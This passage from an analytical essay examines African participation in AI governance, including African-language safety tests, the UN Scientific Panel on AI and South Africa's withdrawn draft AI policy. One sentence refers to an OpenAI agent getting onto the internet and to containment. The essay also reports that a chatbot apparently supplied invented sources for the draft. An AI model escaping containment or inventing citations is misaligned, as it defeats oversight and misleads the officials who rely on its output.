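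The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI risks are distant. It is a weaker argument for taking frontier risk seriously, because a fake audio clip is a present harm. A finance minister could accept everything Iluobe and Selvan say about elections and still decide that loss of control is a problem for the United States and China. To change that minister's mind, they would have to show that African governments can affect the outcome. Their main argument is that a few countries are setting the rules now and that those rules will be hard to change later.

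Their finding on neglect is also somewhat weaker than it sounds. They define "structural" risks as the slower and harder ones, a category that covers both the concentration of power in a few companies and the loss of control over AI. They conclude that African policy documents give these risks seemingly "no attention at all". But by their own account, Kenya's strategy names data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems, and those are surely about concentrated power. Marivate's main subject would count as structural too. Africans do discuss who controls AI, so the real omission seems to be loss of control. (The essay thanks people at a conference of effective altruists, a movement that has put a lot of money into research on catastrophic AI risk, so its authors aren't neutral either.)

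Some African researchers try to connect the two concerns. In *Assessing the case for Africa-centric AI safety evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) define a severe risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP, which for South Africa would be about $20 billion. In Iluobe and Selvan's summary, the paper argues that safety tests from elsewhere don't transfer reliably to places with weaker infrastructure, less state capacity and many more languages. The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a harm sounds futuristic. A faulty translation system used across a national health service might meet the threshold, though a single mistranslation in one clinic would fall far below it.

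A fairly small group of people is making this combined case. Abungu and Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town co-wrote both Ireri's paper and the 2025 agenda, and Shock also commented on Iluobe and Selvan's essay, so the agreement among the three counts for less than if they were independent. But Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who sits on the UN panel with Marivate, also co-wrote the agenda, so the idea has some support beyond specialists in frontier risk.

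### Whether the two concerns compete

Money has moved in both directions between the two fields. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI safety benchmarks, paid for Azime and colleagues' work on African languages. Canadian and British development programmes funded the 2025 safety agenda. These two grants show that one field can gain without the other losing, but they don't show what the largest funders would do if they had to choose.

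Competition for attention is more plausible, because a ministry with a handful of AI specialists can't follow everything. But African governments seem to pay more attention to present harms. Iluobe and Selvan explain that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit into existing rules, while loss of control does not. AI Now and Research ICT Africa are complaining about global safety work, which they think neglects present harms.

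Present harms to speakers of African languages and the risks of frontier AI share some but not all of their causes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse therefore has a reason to fund African-language research, whatever they think about fairness. The panel adds that existing safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and mobile money. Weak outside scrutiny is another shared cause, since companies largely design the tests for their own models and can easily omit a language or a danger.

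Other problems have separate causes and need separate budgets. More Tigrinya text would not have kept OpenAI's agent off the internet, and better containment at OpenAI won't stop a translation system from confusing smallpox with syphilis.

The two aims conflict in at least one area. African labs depend on open-weight models, and the panel says the lack of control over how these models are misused will matter more as they reach dangerous capabilities. If governments responded by restricting the strongest open models, Marivate's lab could keep using a speech recognition model like Whisper, but African developers who wanted to adapt a frontier model would lose their best starting point. Better language coverage also carries a smaller risk of misuse, because a model that writes good isiZulu can also write convincing scams in it.

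Even researchers who want to bring African languages into safety work have to leave most of them for later. Azime and colleagues rate 15 languages, including isiZulu, as fully ready for safety benchmarks and another 10 as mostly ready. Their ranking favours languages with many speakers and a lot of web text that models already translate well. This makes sense for anyone who needs a working test soon, but it means that the languages models handle worst will tend to get safety tests last. The lowest group includes every language outside the FLORES-200 translation benchmark except Nigerian Pidgin. Tshivenda is in this group, and so is isiNdebele, the language Marivate uses in his August 2026 essay to ask whom AI serves.

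## African participation in AI policy and standards

Small groups usually decide questions such as which languages to include in AI safety tests, and Marivate thinks their members come from too few places. He told Forbes Africa that decisions about AI have often come from "only one or a few worldviews". He wants more Africans making these decisions, and more African data and languages in the evidence they use.

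He also wants money to go to local people. "We will not think-tank or 'hire consultants' our way into the future," Marivate writes in his August 2026 essay. He would rather support "Probonarii", a term he credits to Bright Simmons, meaning people who have spent decades making technology useful to their communities without much attention or reward. He doesn't explain his objection to consultants, but presumably it is that they take their knowledge with them when the contract ends.

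Marivate "put [his] hand up" for the UN Scientific Panel because he wanted to share his experience, learn from others and help shape how people think about AI globally. He told Forbes Africa that he doesn't expect the panel's work to lead to a single global framework, and that hearing from a wider range of people is a significant result in itself. By that measure, the panel succeeded as soon as its members joined, but it is harder to tell whether their presence changes anything.

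### The UN Scientific Panel

Governments adopted the panel's rules without a vote in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The secretary-general recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied for the first term, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres. UN officials therefore did most of the choosing before governments voted on the finished list.

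Member states disagreed more openly in that vote, in February 2026, than they had when adopting the resolution. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate began the objection with the words "With sovereignty in mind". Marivate also speaks of sovereignty, but he means a society's ability to choose what to build.

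Eight of the UN AI panel's 40 members are listed under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is 20% of the seats, for a continent with 28% of the UN's member states and a little under a fifth of the world's people. The United States and China have two seats each, or 10% between them, although they produced about 88% of notable AI models in 2025. The distribution of seats is therefore much closer to that of the world's population than to that of the AI industry. However, four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

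The panel writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular topics. The resolution confines it to civilian AI and requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That rules out recommendations, although Mila, the research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, describes their absence from the July 2026 report as a choice that protects the panel from politics. The panel can report that AI models are less safe in isiZulu than in English, but it can't tell regulators to make companies test in isiZulu, and no government has to respond to its findings.

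The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. It adds that inclusion "requires targeted investment, public data sets and benchmark initiatives", which is close to a recommendation and to what Marivate has asked for. The report does not show who proposed that sentence.

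The source of that estimate shows one way a seat can matter. It comes from a 2026 paper whose co-authors include Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member of the panel. For its statement that current AI reflects little of the world's linguistic diversity, the panel cites work on African languages by another member, Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates. Members know the research in their own fields and can get it into a document that governments read. (They may also overrate their own papers.)

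The panel can only assess existing research, and it says the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Its eight African members can point out that nobody has studied how a chatbot affects patients in Limpopo, but the panel can't commission the study. The African evidence Marivate asks for therefore depends on research budgets in African countries.

Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, African governments can't set the panel's questions, although African scientists sit on it.

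Oweke compares this with the UN's climate panel, where governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. That gives governments a stake in the findings, but each cycle takes six to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would describe models no longer in use. The AI panel can report yearly because it is independent, but this also gives governments less reason to heed its findings.

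### From Geneva to New York

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days. Five-minute speeches from all 193 governments would take 16 hours, about all the time available. The meeting formally produces a summary by two co-chairs and no rules, so a delegation could ignore the report's findings on language without breaking any commitment.

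The panel says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account. Its open-ended list of possible topics for briefs includes the environment, child safety, financial markets and space, but not language. Marivate and the other African members could plausibly push for a brief on low-resource languages. Such a brief would be a clearer sign of their influence than their names on a joint report.

The next report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That meeting matters more because its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on which areas of AI governance deserve priority. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues. African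 governments can take part in those consultations directly, and a well-prepared delegation in 2027 could do more to set the agenda than any single member of the panel.

Many governments aren't well prepared for AI governance discussions. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major ones. The UN panel cites this figure and adds that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. UNCTAD published its count in 2025, before the panel and the Dialogue existed. Every government can now attend at least one major discussion, so the count overstates how many are formally excluded today, but it probably still gives a fair idea of which governments lack the staff to prepare.

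### Smart Africa and South Africa's review panel

Marivate also belongs to the African AI Council at Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy. He lists the seat in the byline of his August essay but doesn't discuss the council there. A council attached to an alliance of governments could in principle be closer to decisions than a UN panel of scientists. How close depends on who picks the members, what they publish and whether ministers have to answer them.

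His third seat is on a South African government advisory panel that exists because of an embarrassing mistake. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists the draft's proposals, which included a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable.

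News24 reported that some of the academic sources in South Africa's draft AI policy didn't exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper. Officials had probably used a chatbot to help write the document and hadn't checked its output. In September, Malatsi explained, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", as Whitehead reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

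In May Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the draft. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the group. Besides Marivate, it includes the policy researcher Alison Gillwald, two lawyers, a cybersecurity specialist and a member of the National Planning Commission. In *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, Mzekandaba (2026) sets out how the process works:

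1. The department writes a framing document with the government's priorities and the policy direction for the review.
2. The experts assess the withdrawn draft against that document, recommend changes and suggest real sources to replace the invented ones.
3. The minister takes their recommendations, and officials rewrite the policy.
4. The experts give a final opinion on whether the new draft reflects their advice.

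Much of the agenda-setting happens in the first step, before the experts start. If the framing document leaves out African-language data, Marivate can ask for it, but the department decides whether to include it. The experts have some leverage in the last step because a minister who has already withdrawn one policy would not want to publish a second over their objections, but that leverage depends on the public finding out what they said.

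The experts also work for free. Malatsi told members of parliament that the department would pay only for logistics such as travel and venues, The Citizen reported. The government chose local experts over consultants but didn't invest in them, whereas Marivate calls for both in his essay. Unpaid work also favours people whose employers can spare them, which in this group means universities, law firms and state bodies.

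In May the department planned to send a new draft to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that by late October the cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that the officials rewriting the policy had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

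The government has also changed its plan and now intends to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, as van Rooyen reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026). This could suit health or farming, where the people who know the problems would write the rules. But anyone who wants isiNdebele in public services would have to persuade the health sector, schools and banks separately, and the seven experts advise only on the national document.

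### Standards, tests and data licences

A policy may require AI systems to be safe and explainable, but somebody still has to decide what that involves. DLA Piper asks what would count as a "sufficient" explanation of an AI decision under the withdrawn draft, and what an audit would involve. Technical standards can provide this kind of detail. An AI standard is a written specification, usually agreed by a committee of experts, for building, testing or managing an AI system. The best-known example is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its use of AI. Most standards are voluntary, but a law or a purchasing contract can make one compulsory in practice.

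Small differences in a standard's wording can determine whose problems it addresses. A standard for medical dictation software might require a word error rate below 15% on "a recognised benchmark". A company could pass with English recordings and sell the product to a clinic in Mahikeng, where staff and patients speak Setswana. If the standard instead required a rate below 15% in every language the clinic uses, the original version of OpenAI's Whisper would have failed, because Marivate's lab measured its error rate at 223%. The lab's own version, at 13%, would have passed.

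Marivate has said little about formal standards, and none of his listed talks, interviews or essays is about them. This is a gap in his case, because standards committees do some of the agenda-setting he complains about. South Africa already belongs to ISO, the main international standards body, through its national bureau of standards, so formal membership isn't the main obstacle to taking part. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend them more easily than a university can.

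Marivate has done more to produce the data that tests need. Measuring a speech system's errors in Tshivenda requires recordings of the language and correct transcripts, and his lab has produced both for seven South African languages. A safety test also needs dangerous requests written in the language and speakers who can judge the answers.

A data licence is permission to use a dataset on conditions set by whoever holds the rights. It can let anyone train on the data, bar companies from using it, or make them pay. Under the Esethu licence, companies pay fees that are reinvested locally. Marivate's lab has pointed to this licence as an alternative, but released its own recordings on open terms.

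There are decent reasons for that choice. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so a community that suspected a company of using its recordings without paying would struggle to prove it, and might then have to sue abroad. Fees can also backfire, because a company that has to buy data for a language with few paying customers may leave that language out. A fee works best when the company needs the data and has few other places to get it, which is more likely for isiZulu than for isiNdebele.

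### Whether participation amounts to power

Critics could fairly say that Marivate has gained seats but no power. The UN panel can't recommend policy, the South African experts can't write it, and the country with most of the world's AI computing power voted against the UN panel's membership. Guterres gives the usual reply in the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, where he says the panel lets all governments "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. That claim is much too strong, since a free report doesn't provide a ministry with engineers or computers.

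A government with no AI specialists would otherwise get most of its information about AI from companies that want to sell it something. An independent report is free, and one with eight African authors is somewhat more likely to cover problems that the government recognises. This influence over what governments know is valuable, but no rule has yet come out of it, and South Africa still has no AI policy.

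Another objection is that a handful of experts can't speak for a continent of more than a billion people. The UN panel's members don't formally claim to, since they serve in a personal capacity and governments represent their people at the Dialogue. But people treat the members as representatives anyway, and Marivate encourages this when he talks about bringing in more worldviews. He holds three of these seats at once, and Rosman, who chairs the South African group, has a very similar view. Rosman told Wits University that the major risk is becoming "only consumers of AI systems that are built elsewhere". A farmers' union or a group of isiNdebele teachers might have different worries. Marivate would probably agree, since he urges readers in his essay to look for such people and has spent years building networks where they could be heard, although attending an Indaba meeting doesn't give anybody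 a vote on policy.

The withdrawn draft is the most awkward case for Marivate's argument because South Africans controlled the whole process and still published invented sources, which shows that local control doesn't guarantee competence. His definition of sovereignty is compatible with this, since a government that doesn't check its own references isn't in a good position to weigh its options. Rendani Mbuvha, a statistician at the University of the Witwatersrand, told The Citizen that the episode showed an urgent need to train policymakers in what AI can and can't do. This supports the local investment Marivate wants, but it also suggests that some of the money should go to civil servants before it goes to researchers.

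Defenders of local control can also point out that a South African newsroom caught the mistake within about two weeks, and that a South African minister had to answer for it in parliament. That was possible because the draft was public. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the new version will stay unpublished until cabinet approves it for comment. Until then, the seven unpaid advisers are the main outside check on it.
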